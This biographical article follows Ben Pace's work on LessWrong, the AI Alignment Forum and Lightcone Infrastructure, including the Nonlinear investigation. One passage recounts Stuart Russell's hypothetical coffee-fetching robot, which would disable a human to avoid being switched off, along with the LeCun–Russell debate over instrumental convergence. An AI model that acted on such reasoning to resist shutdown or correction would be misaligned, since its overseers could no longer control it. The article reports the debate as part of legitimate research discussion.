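# Ben Pace: career from LessWrong reader to Lightcone Infrastructure

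## 2011 to early 2018: from reader to co-running the new LessWrong

Ben Pace is an administrator of LessWrong, a web forum for long essays and comments on reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. He works for its parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure. The LessWrong team took that name in October 2021, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021). The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, a site for researchers. Much of the public debate about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, takes place on these two sites. Pace first read LessWrong's founding essays at 14. Six years later he was helping to rebuild the site, and Oliver Habryka, who led that work, described him as "basically co-running the project with me".

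### LessWrong and its decline

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Its general theme, according to Ruben Bloom's *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019), was how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky's motive was AI safety. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he had made less progress on the research than he wanted and had found the people on his mailing list exasperating to reason with, so he turned to teaching the thinking skills he believed the research needed. He did this in the Sequences, a long run of near-daily essays. In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, where other people could also post and readers' votes gave every post, comment and user a score called karma.

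Regulars assumed that everyone else had read the Sequences. The people and groups that grew up around the site call themselves the rationalist community. They overlap with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good and then tries to do it. CEPPA's *The Philosophical Foundations of Effective Altruism* takes this definition from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

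Pace arrived around the time the site was busiest, between 2011 and 2013, when daily page views peaked at more than 15,000. Around 2013 the main writers began to leave. Yudkowsky turned to fan fiction and to research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. Scott Alexander, a regular contributor since the early days, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed its new techniques mostly offline, and many core members now had an in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area. By 2015, according to the EA Forum's *LessWrong* entry, activity was a fraction of what it had been, and some people declared the site dead.

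### Oxford and a conference

Nearly everything public about Pace's early years comes from a short biography he wrote for LessWrong's team page. He read Yudkowsky's completed Sequences in 2011 and says he has followed and contributed to the site and the wider community ever since. At 19 he ran an EA Global conference with Jacob Lagerros, who posts as jacobjacob. He has a computer science degree from Oxford but writes that he "learned more from running the conference."

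Lagerros stayed a collaborator. Posting on the EA Forum as jacobjacob, he reported working on forecasting infrastructure under grants, including one from the EA Long-Term Future Fund. He and Pace later worked together on the LessWrong team. The host of Catalyze Impact's recent online *Q&A with Jacob Lagerros* introduced him as a co-founder of Lightcone and a former researcher at Oxford.

Pace does not name the conference. The most likely candidate is EAGxOxford, which the EA Newsletter (2016) advertised for 18 to 20 November 2016 at Oxford University as the second annual UK conference on effective altruism. Pace, who was 14 in 2011, could well have been 19 that month. The format also fits. *EAGxOxford 2026 applications open* explains that EAGx conferences are regional and community-run, whereas Habryka organised the main EA Global conferences of 2015 and 2016. However, the newsletter did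 not name the Oxford organisers, so the identification remains an inference. If it is right, two students put on a weekend with the philosopher Derek Parfit and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the bill. Parfit did speak, and James Aung later pointed EA Forum readers to a transcript of his talk on the non-identity problem (whether an act can wrong future people who would not have existed without it).

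The biography gives no dates for Pace's degree. On the usual English timetable, a student who was 19 in November 2016 would finish a three-year course in the summer of 2018 at the earliest. Yet in *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017), the rebuilding team told its first testers that Habryka and Pace were already working on the site full-time. Pace may have taken leave from Oxford or done both at once, or the conference may have been an earlier one, but neither the biography nor the team's announcements make clear which.

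### Who rebuilt the site

Matthew Graves was the first person to take responsibility for the failing forum. He was a long-standing user who posts as Vaniver and had worked as a data scientist before moving to MIRI. Until then nobody had clear authority over the forum. A user named Alexandros complained that he could not tell who owned or moderated LessWrong, and argued that any revival needed a leader whom people accepted. Someone proposed Graves, others agreed in the comments, and he became the forum's "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title that programmers give to the head of an open-source project.

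Graves had the mandate but, by his own account, lacked some of the skills and never quite had the time. About two years later, in early 2017, he talked to Habryka, who had studied computer science and mathematics at Berkeley and had been strategic director of the Centre for Effective Altruism's US branch. Habryka had wanted to work on LessWrong for a while, but had held off for some months because he vaguely expected Arbital, another platform for explanatory writing, to solve the same problems, which it never did.

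By that September, Habryka had spent four months mostly coding and had done dozens of user interviews. Raymond Arnold, a community organiser who had worked at Spotify, did web development part-time. Graves supported and oversaw the work part-time from MIRI. Eric Rogstad helped with the site's architecture at the start, and Harmanas Chopra helped with karma and the interviews.

Pace's share of the work is harder to measure than Habryka's. Habryka described Pace as "co-running" the project, which was generous given that Habryka was writing most of the code. Graves (2017), in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*, credited Habryka with "the lion's share" and listed Pace among five people who had helped. The two descriptions are compatible if one is about the code and the other about running the project. The jobs Habryka attributed to Pace involved writing and conversation: helping to write the long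 public statement of the plan, thinking out the norms that moderators should encourage, and preparing, with Habryka, an explanation of the karma system. Pace had also turned a Facebook discussion between Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong and others into a LessWrong post so that people could find it again, which Habryka cited as an example of what the new site should make easy.

The Centre for Effective Altruism gave the project an $80,000 grant and Rogstad gave $10,000, for salaries and maintenance. The project legally belonged to CFAR, which handled the accounting and let donors claim tax relief.

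### The plan

Habryka began his case for the project by arguing that good discussions were still happening in 2017, but many of them were on Facebook, where people forgot them within a week. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, had argued that the community needed a single conversation, in which people could rely on shared concepts and had to answer one another's objections. Habryka compared the situation to physics with no journals and only one textbook, about ten years old. He wanted writers to be able to add to the textbook, and to replace parts of it if their arguments were good enough. The new site therefore let any user assemble posts into a sequence that others could vote and comment on, and it presented the core writings in a design meant to resemble a book.

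None of this was practical on the old software, a copy of Reddit's code from 2008 or 2009. Almost every volunteer developer who tried to work on it gave up. Habryka wrote that adding a simple feature such as link posts had meant three weeks of getting permissions and then hiring a contractor, and that he could now build it in an afternoon. The team wrote a new codebase with current web tools. The Centre for Effective Altruism later adopted the new codebase for its own forum (*EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement*), which is decent evidence that the engineering was sound.

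LessWrong had relied on a few moderators with crude tools, who tended to burn out or provoke a backlash. The team also proposed a "Sunshine Regiment", a fairly large group of trusted users with limited powers. They would be able to hide a comment or suspend a thread for a while, so that tempers could cool before anyone made a final decision. Users above some karma threshold would also be able to flag a post as spam, which would hide it from everyone except the moderators. The moderators would remove this power from anyone who misused it.

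The most technical proposal was to weight votes by the standing of the voter. Under "Eigenkarma", a user's standing depends on how much support the user gets from people who themselves have high standing. That sounds circular, and it is, but linear algebra can handle it. In the simplest version, let wᵢⱼ be the share of user j's upvotes that go to user i. Then the standings r have to satisfy

rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ

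for every user at once, which makes the list of standings an eigenvector of the table of votes. Google's PageRank ranks web pages on the same principle. A commenter warned about fake accounts that upvote each other, and suggested anchoring the whole calculation in a few accounts that the site's owners trust.

What the team had actually built by September 2017 was much simpler. The weight of a vote was the logarithm, to base 5, of the voter's karma. A user with 25 karma had a vote worth 2, and a user with 3,125 karma had a vote worth 5, so 125 times the karma bought only two and a half times the influence. Critics had a different worry, that karma rewards people for posting a lot. One commenter under *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* offered a correction:

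K = (U − 3D) × P^0.3 / R

Here U and D are a user's weighted upvotes and downvotes, P is the number of posts and comments, and R is how many times people have read them. A user who posts ten times as much, with the same reception per reading, gets only about twice the score. Another user objected that dividing by readings would penalize popular articles, since readers who see a high score are less likely to upvote.

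The last problem was that authors like Alexander preferred to write on their own blogs because they wanted independence. The team offered to copy posts automatically from outside blogs to LessWrong, and to let trusted authors moderate the comments under their own posts by their own rules. The team hoped that different styles of moderation would then compete.

### Alexander's doubts and Habryka's reply

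Alexander did not think any of the revival projects he had seen would work. In a Reddit comment, he listed eight reasons for LessWrong's decline. The last was a vicious circle in which the site's reputation as a bad place to post drove good writers elsewhere, leaving mostly newcomers to post, which made the reputation worse. He thought the revival projects addressed only that problem and part of his seventh point, the muddled division of the site into sections for important and casual posts.

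Those six were mainly about Yudkowsky and the sort of people he attracted. Yudkowsky could write about decision theory, self-help and metaphysics so that they felt like parts of one philosophy, while other people's posts on the same subjects read like a random bulletin board. He could also be original without being a crackpot, in fields where most people who try end up as crackpots. Much of what his followers posted was embarrassing to be associated with, and the audience was an awkward mix of accomplished engineers and very young people who had found a group to belong to. The rule against politics was vague and hardly anyone enforced it. One user had worked out how to use the karma system to harass people he disagreed with.

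Habryka accepted most of the description, and said he had put as much time into the first five points as into the politics and the layout. He argued that embarrassing posts are normal, because even undergraduates say naive things when asked how to reform their field, and a forum that encourages newcomers to have opinions should expect worse. He thought people learn by having someone explain why their ideas are bad, which takes at least four years at a university. His interviews suggested that LessWrong users needed three to six months before they felt comfortable commenting often, and six to eight months before they posted often. He therefore wanted to keep allowing bad essays but stop showing them to everybody. A new post would appear first on its author's own page, and moderators or users with high karma could then promote it to the front page.

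Pace began reading LessWrong at 14 and became one of the people in charge of it, the sort of apprenticeship Habryka had in mind. But one case is not enough to tell how many good writers the beginners had driven away.

The reply is weaker on Yudkowsky. Habryka named half a dozen writers who he thought could cover the same topics with a similar focus, but one of them, Alexander, had a blog. Habryka's more basic answer was that the question was backwards, because any forum decays unless somebody has the authority and money to keep fixing it. Nobody had had both at LessWrong for years, so he didn't find its decline mysterious.

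Alexander's prediction turned out wrong. Activity recovered after the relaunch and then held steady, according to the EA Forum entry. It is less clear whether his diagnosis was wrong, because the site gained a full-time team at about the same time that Yudkowsky, its former star writer, returned and published his book *Inadequate Equilibria* there chapter by chapter. It is hard to say how much each contributed to the recovery.

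### The beta and the vote

The new site opened to the public on 20 September 2017 at a temporary address, lesserwrong.com. Pace and Habryka helped users with problems through a chat button in the corner of the page. The team had promised from the start to hold a vote before the new site took over the real address, and anyone who had at least 1,000 karma that September could take part. Graves wanted the community to have a way out in case the new design was a mistake.

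The vote came in March 2018, later than the team had hoped. In *Leaving beta*, Graves (2018) now credited "the actual work" to Habryka, Arnold and Pace together, and described himself as something like the team's "senior rationalist". The move would not happen if more than half of the votes went against it. Graves wrote that Trike, the company that hosted the old site, was struggling to apply security patches and wanted to be rid of it. If the move was rejected and no other team stepped in, LessWrong would become a static archive of old essays.

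In the comments on *Leaving beta*, many users thanked the team, and many of them also complained. The comment editor converted symbols into formatting as people typed, so a pasted link containing underscores could turn italic and break. One user wanted to vote "migrate later", but that wasn't an option. An organiser in San Francisco pointed out that LessWrong was still the main source of newcomers to the local meetup, and that the feature for listing meetups was barely ready. Some users had already switched to GreaterWrong, a faster alternative interface made by an outside developer, and a few would have preferred the archive.

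The *LW migration announcement* (2018) reported 102 votes to migrate and 15 to archive. Migration won 87% of the vote, but only 117 of the 376 eligible veterans took part, so just over a quarter of those eligible chose the new site. The move began on the evening of 22 March 2018, and the team threw a launch party in Berkeley two weeks later.

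## 2018 to 2021: editing alignment debate and writing about communication

In March 2018, the month of the vote on moving to the new site, Pace published two essays on LessWrong about how people come to know things together, which was also the purpose of the rebuilt site.

### Common knowledge

*The Costly Coordination Mechanism of Common Knowledge* appeared on 15 March. Someone had pointed out to Pace that no good standard post explained how societies use common knowledge, and he wanted one he could link to. LessWrong's *Common Knowledge* entry defines information as common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

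The essay opens with three puzzles: why dictators try hard to suppress free speech, why two people on a date who both want sex often avoid saying so, and why many religions gather the whole village to repeat the same words. Pace thought common knowledge explained all three, but he first had to separate two situations that people easily confuse. In this table, Anne's payoff comes first and Bob's second.

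| What they do | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Anne cooperates, Bob defects | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Anne defects, Bob cooperates | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Anne does better by defecting whatever Bob does, since she gets 4 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. The same is true of Bob, so both defect and get 1 each. Pace's examples include military spending and doping in tennis. In the coordination problem, nobody gains by betraying the other, but if both are defecting, whoever switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Both defecting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a state that nobody can improve by changing only their own action. Both cooperating is also a Nash equilibrium, but to get there Anne and Bob have to switch at the same time.

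Pace illustrated this with a story from Michael Chwe's book *Rational Ritual*. You and a colleague are on a crowded bus when a mutual acquaintance shouts from the pavement, inviting you both for a drink. You would both like to go, but neither wants to get off alone. You heard the shout, but your colleague may not have. Even if she did, she may not know that you heard it, and then she will stay on the bus. If you catch each other's eye and nod, you can both get off, because each of you sees that the other has understood.

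A dictator's subjects are in the same position as the passengers. Many would join a revolt if they knew that others would, and free speech would let them find out. People use religious ceremonies to create common knowledge, since everyone there hears the words and sees everyone else hearing them. The couple on the date avoid creating it, so that a refusal needn't change anything between them. Creating common knowledge takes effort, hence the "costly" in the title. One reader had watched an employer grow from about 60 people to about 130, and said that the informal ways of building common knowledge broke down before management replaced them.

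Another commenter doubted that common knowledge in the strict sense ever exists, because each further level of "she knows that I know" can only lower the probability that the whole chain holds. If every level held with 99% probability given the one before, a hundred levels would hold about 37% of the time and a thousand almost never. The commenter thought that people on a bus just start from the socially expected action and adjust it a little. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience* (PNAS, 2026), co-written by the psychologist Steven Pinker, addresses the same problem and proposes that people coordinate by tracking only a few levels. That is enough for Pace's examples, though on that account the strict definition describes an ideal rather than how people actually think.

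Another reader objected that a group can agree on a plan and still be wrong about the payoffs. Pace had said that the essay's definitions should be right, but that the examples in the second half were more speculative and probably contained mistakes.

### Sharing models

Two weeks later Pace published *A Sketch of Good Communication*, which became the first post in a sequence called "Share Models, Not Beliefs". It starts with a question that people worried about AI often ask each other: by what year do you give a 50% chance of human-level AI? They would then try to shift each other's dates, for instance by citing an expert. Pace thought the causal model behind the date was the interesting part. One person might reason from how the brain learns, another from how long evolution took, and a third from the number of new PhDs in machine learning. Two people could name the same year and still recommend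 opposite strategies, which Pace didn't count as agreement.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each person starts with a model of the world that gives some probability.
2. They talk until each understands how the other sees the world.
3. Each combines the two models and works out a new probability.

In his example, one speaker has been thinking about growth in the number of average researchers, and expects human-level AI much later than the other speaker does. The conversation then turns to the very best researchers, whose leaps of insight the rest of the field can build on. After adding those leaps to the model, the first speaker expects human-level AI earlier than the other speaker does. To use invented numbers, suppose the first speaker began with a 30% probability of human-level AI by some year, and the other with 60%. Averaging would give 45%, but exchanging models could take the first speaker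 to 70% if the leaps combine with other reasons for fast progress that only the first speaker had considered. Raymond Arnold later wrote that he hadn't really considered that people could leave a conversation with more extreme views than either had at the start.

Pace mainly warned against skipping the second step. In his view, a person who adopts an expert's number without changing their own model has learned nothing. He thought it was worse to discard the model for disagreeing with the expert, because that person can no longer notice when they are confused. He accepted that a logistics team that needs to decide quickly might go straight to an answer. For research, he preferred to spend an hour or two on the models first: "Don't practice coming to agreement; practice exchanging models."

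In the comments, Jan Kulveit raised the most difficult objection, which was that much of what an expert knows is intuition, built up from thousands of examples and impossible to explain. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could show part of its search through possible moves, but not the sense of a good move that it had acquired in training. People also invent reasons for their intuitions, and may give up a sound intuition when someone refutes the invented reason. Pace answered that one can still judge whether an expert is trustworthy, and that the most valuable work is making intuitions explicit. He later said that he had missed Kulveit's point. People often reduce their experience to a feeling and lose the experience itself, so they no longer have the evidence to share. He borrowed Arnold's example of a libertarian and a communitarian Christian who disagree about society only because one has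 repeatedly seen trust fail and the other has repeatedly seen it work. The concession limits the method quite a lot, since Pace had also written that the most important communication challenges concern deep intuitions.

Qiaochu Yuan objected that dates matter because they affect whether to save for retirement or have children. Pace replied that they were one relevant question among several. For example, whether current machine learning methods can reach human-level AI affects the date, but also which safety research is worth doing and where to recruit for it. Yuan agreed that calling timelines "the" decision-relevant question had been too strong.

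A third commenter, rk, thought it sometimes makes sense just to use the expert's answer, because learning the expert's model would take too long. Four weeks later, Pace (2018) addressed deferring to experts in general in *Form Your Own Opinions*. He agreed that the expert is probably closer to the truth, but argued that a model connected to everything else you know makes more predictions than a memorised expert opinion, so you find out sooner when it is wrong. One of his made-up forecasters reasons that evolution took 10⁹ years to get from simple cells to human brains, and that human developers are 10⁶ times as efficient, which leaves 10³ years from the first computers, or the year 2956. The forecast looks silly, but refuting it will teach the forecaster something about evolution or engineering. Pace therefore advised people to form an opinion first, then learn the expert's model, and then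 combine the two.

This is good advice for someone who will work on a subject for years, but it doesn't really answer rk, who raised the case where the learning isn't worth the time. The follow-up also got a much lower vote score than the original, 34 against 210. The only comment under it is from Pace: "oops i was supposed to be working and now i have this".

### The AI Alignment Forum

The LessWrong team's next large project was a separate site for alignment researchers. The beta was announced on 10 July 2018 and the site officially launched on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. The new site replaced a smaller forum that MIRI had maintained for two years.

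Researchers wanted to talk to one another without explaining the basics every time, but a field also needs a way for newcomers to prove themselves. As Habryka (2018) described in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, the team addressed both needs by linking the Forum to LessWrong. Only members could post directly on the Forum, but everything they posted there also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could reply. Members could promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the Forum. If someone's work was promoted often and earned enough of the Forum's separate karma, the system would recommend them to the moderators as a possible member.

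It is hard to say how much of this was Pace's work. Habryka wrote the launch announcement. *Introducing the AI Alignment Forum (FAQ)*, by Habryka, Pace and colleagues, lists Habryka, Pace, Arnold and Jim Babcock as the development team without specifying each person's role. The Forum began with 50 to 100 members. In a survey of people invited to the beta, 34 respondents said they most wanted theoretical alignment research and were much less interested in forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Together they expected to write about one post and three comments a day. Nearly three years later, the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* listed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day. Several hundred researchers had contributed by then, so the original members didn't necessarily write more than they expected.

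### The Writing Days

Pace's own part is clearer in the AI Alignment Writing Days. MIRI ran a summer programme for people interested in alignment research, and on 10 July 2018, the day of the beta announcement, participants had the whole day to write up ideas they had been thinking about and post them to the Forum. Pace (2019) collected the 28 resulting posts in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*. Some authors were established MIRI researchers, such as Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Linda Linsefors wrote three posts, on probability, the Sleeping Beauty problem and betting. The day's posts have a median score of about 15 points, but Garrabrant's post on when to use Bayesian probability has 87.

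The programme repeated the exercise on 22 August 2019. Pace's *Announcement* (2019) explained that participants were practising the skills needed to do research through a forum. LessWrong normally received five or six posts a day, so nobody could read and answer 28 at once. Pace promised to share the posts again over the following weeks, a few at a time. His *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #1* counts 34 posts written in less than 24 hours. His *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (2019) lists 32 of them, along with his announcement. The highest-scoring is Daniel Kokotajlo's "The Commitment Races problem", about the danger that rational agents will rush to make binding commitments before others do. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) highlighted the post and directed readers to Pace's roundups.

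Pace was not a specialist in most of what he was summarising, and he said so. In *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #2* he called John Wentworth's way of representing mathematics through cause and effect "weird and surprising", and added that he was new to a lot of it. He also swapped two proposed conditions for acceptable behaviour by an AI system, and corrected the post after Evan Hubinger pointed out the mistake. Hubinger's condition concerned how easily people could train an acceptable system, while Paul Christiano's concerned how easily a system could choose an acceptable action. As well as summarising posts, Pace gave his own views. Vojta Kovarik had suggested ways to avoid the word "agency" because he thought it lacked substance. Pace disagreed, arguing that people used the word for something real that they couldn't yet formalise.

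He also wrote a post that day asking why the gap between the best and the average human intellect is so large compared with the gap in other species. He called his question rambling and recommended the answers, by Matthew Graves and Carl Shulman. Years later he again worked with writers on a deadline, at the Inkhaven residency.

### The debate on instrumental convergence

The best-known piece Pace edited in this period was a debate on Facebook. In 2019 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short article in which they argued that intelligence doesn't bring with it a drive to dominate. LeCun shared it on Facebook, where several well-known researchers replied. Pace copied the exchange to the Alignment Forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

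Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to pursue certain means, such as gaining power and staying switched on. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose a human will switch the robot off first with probability p, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1, leaving the human alone is worth 1 − p on average and pressing the button is worth 1. The robot's best strategy is therefore to press the button, however small p is, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct.

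Zador replied that killing people is risky, because they retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In the terms of Russell's example, an attack is worthwhile only if its probability q of losing the coffee is smaller than p. A robot too powerful to be threatened by retaliation would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he had claimed only that pressing was optimal in the example as he defined it. He added that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid.

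LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared the concern to worrying about cars without brakes. He argued that designers would put safeguards into the objective and add more when something went wrong. If that failed, he said, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power. Russell replied that companies were already giving powerful systems the wrong objectives, such as maximising clicks on social media. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped doing that several years before. Russell took this as proof of his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and then had to change it.

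By the end the disagreement was narrower. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to change it. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio also worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. This is the best reply to LeCun's comparison with cars, because engineers learned to make cars safe by studying accidents that society could survive. Bengio was more hopeful than Russell about finding a solution. He also worried that a greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system on purpose.

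Pace added very little, and did not analyse the arguments or say who had won. He improved the formatting, fixed typos, offered to make changes for anyone he had quoted, and praised the participants, especially Bengio for his facilitation. He also linked to a version on LessWrong where people outside the field could comment. One reader thanked him for rescuing the debate from Facebook, saying that a thread there was a terrible format for a public debate and that they would never have found it.

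### The LessWrong Review and the books

That reader was writing for the LessWrong Review, a yearly process the team had started with posts from 2018. Karma mostly reflects what people think of a post when it is new. For the Review, users wait at least a year, then nominate posts that have stayed useful, review them, and vote.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI nominated the debate post with reservations. He didn't think it stood up well on its own, but thought it could help orient people new to alignment, perhaps with an analysis by Pace or someone else. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, disagreed in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He thought the debate would confuse newcomers because nobody in it had identified the right question, which was how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a system will learn to seek it. In the version of the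 review on the Alignment Forum, he called the debate historically important but argued that it didn't belong in the Review because the participants hadn't significantly changed their minds. Turner has a point about the coffee example, in which Russell showed that seeking power can be optimal and Zador showed that it need not be, but neither tried to estimate how often it would be.

The first Review ended in January 2020, and Pace announced the outcome in *2018 Review*. Of 430 eligible voters, 59 voted on 75 posts, and 39 users wrote 120 reviews. Pace said several reviews had substantially changed his mind. The team planned to use the votes to put together a book.

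It became *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, a set of five small volumes on epistemology, agency, coordination, curiosity and alignment, published in December 2020. A second set, *The Engines of Cognition*, followed in December 2021, with four volumes of essays from 2019 on trust, modularity, incentives and failure. Pace credits the work on the books to himself and Lagerros. In his LessWrong biography, he calls them professionally published "cute books of the best new content".

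Pace was publishing his own essay when *A Sketch of Good Communication* went into the epistemology volume, though other users had supported it. Kaj Sotala nominated it as a description of what LessWrong should ideally be about, and Zack M. Davis nominated it because he often felt pressure to agree with whoever he was talking to. Arnold, who worked with Pace, also nominated it. Only 59 people voted, so the books are a fair guide to what the site's most committed users valued, but not an outside judgement of its work.

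## 2021 to 2023: Lightcone's offices and the Nonlinear investigation

Habryka had wanted to revive LessWrong because he thought the community around it could do a lot for the long-term future. By October 2021 the team had taken on other work with the same aim, so it became Lightcone Infrastructure, with LessWrong as one of several projects. Another was the S-Process, software that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund use to decide on grants. The most ambitious was a campus for a thousand people in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Habryka invited applications from anyone who wanted to build it.

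Habryka led the organisation. Pace was on the small campus team with Habryka and Lagerros, and managed its first project, an office in Berkeley.

### The Berkeley office

The Lightcone Offices opened in August 2021 for people working on EA, rationalist projects and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there. New researchers from SERI MATS, an alignment mentoring programme, came for two and a half months at a time. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices in total, including guests and partygoers.

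Each month Lightcone spent about $70,000 on rent, $35,000 on food and drink and $5,000 on contractors. With staff time, the total was roughly $1.4 million a year. Pace thought the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be. The team had started in a WeWork to find out quickly whether anyone wanted an office, and had it running within three weeks. The team then stayed for about a year on flexible terms while looking for a permanent home. In 2022 Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel, with a loan of about $16 million from Tallinn. Lightcone planned to move the office into the hotel, which later became the Lighthaven campus.

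Instead, on 26 January 2023, Pace told members that the office would close for good on 24 March. He had already interviewed the heads of the three organisations and 13 other people for about 45 minutes each to find out how closing would affect them. They told him about benefits he hadn't known of, and he became more hopeful about building something similar in future.

### Why it closed

The crypto exchange FTX had collapsed two months before the announcement. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest donors to effective altruism, and the FTX Future Fund had paid for part of Lightcone's work in 2022. Habryka and Pace each explained their reasons in messages to the office, and Habryka later published those messages.

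Habryka no longer believed in the office's purpose. He had assumed that the EA, rationalist and alignment communities were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping them grow was among the best things he could do. He had begun to doubt this before FTX collapsed, and the collapse made his doubts much stronger. He now thought the risk of doing harm was too high to justify the money and effort.

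Someone asked how an office could do harm. Habryka answered that FTX was an outlier in scale but not very different in kind from the wider community, where he saw a similar carelessness about honesty and readiness to justify aggressive plans by their expected results. He also thought that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably brought dangerous AI closer. He guessed that even a safety technique, training models on human ratings of their answers, had removed an obstacle to selling the models and so attracted investment.

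Some of this went back to a list of worries he had written in October 2022. Influential people had been asking him to delete LessWrong posts, and he thought they mostly wanted to protect reputations. He had also given in to the pressure he felt to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the office, which he thought was probably "a terrible mistake". But he suspected he was rationalising, since people who feel alienated as their surroundings become more professional often find elaborate reasons why the old ways were better.

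Pace agreed with the decision, but much of his message was about offices in general. He thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week, and preferably half, in a place to understand its culture, which was hard with two sites. He also thought offices were hard to experiment with, because once people have desks the organisers mostly have to stay out of their way. He would have preferred to meet the SERI MATS participants at a four-day workshop and then invest in a few of them.

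Pace was most disappointed that members hadn't done more for one another. Few new projects had come out of the office, except among people who already knew each other well. He looked for songs, stories and in-jokes as signs that people cared about a place. Soon after the office opened, he had felt that nobody was going to commit themselves that fully. He imagined replacing it with something like a continuous festival of workshops and retreats for different audiences.

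Pace's view of the wider community was about as bleak as Habryka's. He thought much of the community's resources had gone to FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the philosopher Will MacAskill's public career, none of which seemed to him to be built on the values he cared about, such as integrity and truth-seeking. Organisations that did share those values, including MIRI and CFAR, had closed or gone without support. He thought many newcomers wanted an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. One member told him that when newcomers asked about research, it was often impossible to tell whether the subject interested them or they were working out how to get rewarded. Pace also thought the alignment field had little innovation and bad politics.

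Pace held himself partly responsible, because he had helped decide who got in. Over the previous year he had relied heavily on applicants' standing in EA, such as major funding or widely read research, and he no longer trusted that as a sign of good work or good motives. He said he had written these impressions down quickly, but he had spent a year and a half reading applications and checking references, so he had seen more newcomers than most people.

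### How the investigation began

In early March 2023, less than three weeks before the office closed, Kat Woods and Drew Spartz asked to visit for a week. They ran Nonlinear with Drew's brother Emerson. According to the EA Forum, Nonlinear aims to research, fund and start AI safety projects, and by December 2023 it had received nearly $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $250,000 from the FTX Future Fund.

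Woods supplied good references, but someone else told Pace that former employees felt Nonlinear had taken advantage of them. Pace let the visit go ahead, because otherwise anyone could get a person banned with a vague anonymous complaint. He told Woods about his concern. On the first day, an office member told him privately that they knew two people who had had terrible experiences at Nonlinear and were afraid to speak.

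In *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023), Pace explained that he had first wanted to post a one-paragraph warning on the office's Slack. The person who had come to him objected that this could bring retaliation against the two former employees, whom Pace calls Alice and Chloe. The fear was that readers would shrug off a weak accusation, and that Nonlinear would then quietly damage their careers. Pace concluded that people would take the accusations seriously only if he could vouch for them, which he couldn't do without investigating.

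He had never done this kind of work. In *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*, the EA Forum's page of his comments, he points out that he had also never run an office before Lightcone's, a web forum before LessWrong, or a conference before EAGxOxford 2016, which he and Lagerros organised as students. He was also thinking of FTX. People already knew of serious accusations against Bankman-Fried when he was a fairly minor figure, and Pace wanted to catch people like that before they became powerful.

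### Method and publication

Pace spoke to 10 to 15 people who had dealt with Nonlinear, mostly in confidence, and read messages and other documents. In the report he estimated that the work took 100 to 200 hours, but a week later he counted about 320 over six months. Habryka put the total for all of Lightcone's staff at somewhat over 1,000 hours. Pace finished a first draft on 15 June and had written consent from Alice and Chloe on 30 August.

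Pace told Nonlinear about the planned report only on the Friday before it came out. He had promised his sources to keep it quiet until then, and believed they wouldn't have given him evidence otherwise. He then talked to the three founders for about three hours and wrote a summary of their side for the report. Emerson Spartz called it a good summary. The founders said several claims were false and asked for a week to gather proof, but Pace and Habryka refused. As the publication date approached, the founders threatened to sue Lightcone for libel if it published without waiting.

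Spencer Greenberg, a well-known member of the community, saw a draft the day before publication and warned of errors. Pace corrected some of them, including his use of negative reviews by employees of Emerson Spartz's former company that were written after Spartz had left. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent messages that cast doubt on another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change the text.

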